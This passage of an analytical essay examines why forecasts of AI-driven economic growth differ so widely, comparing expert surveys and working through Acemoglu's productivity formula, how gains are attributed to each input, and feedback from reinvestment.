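Cunningham compares forecasts of extra growth that range from almost zero to 30 percentage points. In the survey, the middle half of economists expect total growth of 2 to 3 percent a year up to 2029, and all respondents had to assume that AI would progress at least as fast as in the slow scenario. Their answers therefore can't explain why Acemoglu's and Epoch AI's forecasts are so far apart. Cunningham's table can't show whether economists would predict explosive growth if they came to expect better AI.

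A later survey gives some indication that economists wouldn't raise their growth forecasts much if they thought rapid AI progress was more likely. In February 2026, researchers put a shorter version of the questions to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions the same experts every month. Karger and colleagues compare the results with their own. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, twice the figure in the main survey. But the median growth forecast was still 2.5 percent up to 2029, and only 3.0 percent for 2045 to 2049. The two surveys questioned different economists, so the comparison doesn't prove that anyone became more optimistic about AI without changing their growth forecast.

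The panel also included 51 computer scientists. Their median probability of rapid progress was 15 percent, compared with 20 percent for the economists. Yet they expected rapid progress to bring growth of 5.0 percent a year up to 2029, while the economists expected 3.0 percent. The two groups differ over AI's effect on the economy, and the economists are, if anything, more optimistic about AI progress. Both groups read the same description of rapid progress, though the computer scientists may have imagined more powerful AI.

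Some people in the AI industry expect far more growth than either profession does. Moll and Imas cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who says AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who writes of 30 percent or more. They point to Cunningham's table and say predictions of double-digit growth are common among AI insiders. The AI experts in the main survey were more cautious, though about half of them work in the industry. As a group, they put only a 10 percent chance on growth above 9.3 percent in the late 2040s, even after rapid progress. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor, who took part as a superforecaster, had expected other participants to predict smaller effects than he did, but he writes in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* that the extent of the disagreement still shocked him.

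Researchers who take explosive growth seriously don't think capability settles the matter either. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. They still put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at only about 50 percent if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour. Their open questions include how strictly governments will regulate AI, which physical bottlenecks will appear and how much superhuman abilities are worth. A better forecast of what AI can do would not answer these questions.

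AI Frontiers traces the range of forecasts to disagreements about whether AI will master tasks that are hard to check, whether institutions will slow its use, and whether it can automate research. It attributes the gap between Acemoglu and Korinek to the disagreement about hard-to-check tasks, and the gap between Goldman Sachs and the OECD to the one about institutions. Goldman Sachs's labour productivity forecast of 1.5 points a year is about two to four times the OECD's 0.4 to 0.9. On this account, capability explains the widest gap and economics explains smaller ones. Cunningham could therefore be right about the extremes, and Karger and colleagues about most economists.

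Cunningham appears not to have published a reply. Karger and colleagues accept that the contrast with his view would be weaker if respondents understood the scenarios differently.

### Better AI in Acemoglu's formula

Another way to measure the effect of capability is to change the inputs of a single forecast. Suppose that AI could do 60 percent of work instead of Acemoglu's 20, that firms could profitably use it for 80 percent of that work instead of 23, and that it saved 60 percent of labour costs instead of 27. These values are only illustrative. With labour's share of costs unchanged, Acemoglu's formula gives

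0.60 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.535 = 0.154.

TFP rises by 15.4 percent over ten years, or roughly 1.5 points a year, which is 23 times Acemoglu's estimate. GATE's figure of 30 points a year is another 20 times higher. The increase over Acemoglu's estimate therefore covers about half of the distance to GATE's figure on a logarithmic scale, but only 5 percent of it in percentage points, so anyone who says capability explains "half the gap" needs to specify the scale.

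Capability accounts for only part of the increase. The share of tasks that firms can profitably automate also depends partly on what AI costs, regulation, the size of firms and how hard it is to reorganise work. If AI improves but that share stays at 23 percent, the ten-year gain is 4.4 percent, or about 0.4 percentage points a year.

### Why the shares depend on the order

If the inputs change one at a time, the amount each adds depends on which changes first, because the inputs multiply.

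| Change | Added to the ten-year TFP gain if made first | Added if made last |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of work, 20% to 60% | 1.3 points | 10.3 points |
| Profitable share of exposed work, 23% to 80% | 1.6 points | 11.0 points |
| Saving in labour costs, 27% to 60% | 0.8 points | 8.5 points |

The total increase is 14.7 points in every case. If an economist counts the exposed share and the saving as capability, and the profitable share as adoption, capability accounts for 26 percent of the increase when AI improves first and 89 percent when adoption comes first. The order matters because AI adds little until many firms can use it and it saves them a substantial amount, so whichever change comes second accounts for most of the increase.

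Logarithms can be used to divide the proportional increase among the three factors in a way that doesn't depend on the order in which they are changed. Exposure accounts for 35 percent of the increase, the profitable share for 40 percent and the saving for 25 percent. But a government planning its budget needs to know the percentage points of growth, and there is no single correct way to divide those among the factors.

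### Why the formula is unreliable here

Acemoglu's formula works for small changes, but in this example AI affects 48 percent of the economy and cuts costs there by 32 percent (0.60 × 0.535). After a 32 percent cut, the same spending buys 47 percent more, which the formula leaves out. Including this and the falling share of spending on tasks that become cheaper (at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5) raises the estimated gain from 15 percent to about 19 percent.

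The choice of inputs is a larger source of error. When firms automate more tasks, they add ones for which AI is only slightly cheaper than a person. So 80 percent of exposed tasks are unlikely to become profitable to automate while the average saving also more than doubles, unless AI becomes very cheap or very good at nearly all of them. The formula also assumes that people who lose work to AI find equally productive work elsewhere, which is a reasonable approximation when AI affects 5 percent of the economy but a strong assumption when it affects half.

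### Reinvestment, research and speed

Higher productivity encourages investment, so in Acemoglu's estimates GDP rises 1.8 to 2.4 times as much as TFP. The same ratios would turn a TFP gain of 15.4 percent into a GDP gain of 27 to 36 percent, or 2.4 to 3.2 points a year. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek allow another point for faster innovation, which brings the total to between 3.4 and 4.2 points. An economy that would otherwise grow at 2 percent a year would then grow at around 6 percent. The extra point for innovation could be too generous, because research adds little by 2030 in the later model by Korinek, Jones and colleagues.

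The rest of the gap to 30 points depends partly on how quickly GDP rises. A 27 percent rise adds 2.4 points a year if it takes ten years, but almost 13 points a year if it takes two. In GATE, growth reaches 12 percent a year when AI does 40 percent of tasks, even with obstacles to investment and to workers changing jobs. Although that is a smaller share of work than AI affects in the example above, GATE's growth is much faster because compute and automation increase quickly and nothing delays firms' use of AI. A forecaster who agrees with Epoch AI about the pace of capability growth but expects adoption to take twenty years would predict much lower annual growth.

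Sustained growth of 30 percent also requires a process that keeps repeating. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) looks for one in the past 10,000 years, when growth accelerated greatly. For most of that time, rising output led to more labour as well as more capital and better technology, because richer societies supported more people. Rising output stopped having this effect on labour when people in rich countries began to have fewer children, and growth in output per person has been roughly constant in the leading economies for the past 150 years. AI that could replace workers would restore the effect, since extra output could pay for more AI labour.

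Acemoglu's formula has no such feedback. Even if AI could do all work, firms could profitably use it everywhere, and it eliminated labour costs, the formula would give a TFP gain of 53.5 percent over ten years, or 4.4 points a year. No assumption about capability can raise the annual figure to 30. Cunningham could fairly answer that nobody would use the formula for such AI, and that a forecaster who came to expect full automation would choose a different model. Beliefs about AI would then also determine which economic model people use. But when Karger and colleagues asked economists to assume that AI would outperform people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the economists' median forecast for the late 2040s was still growth of 3.5 percent a year.
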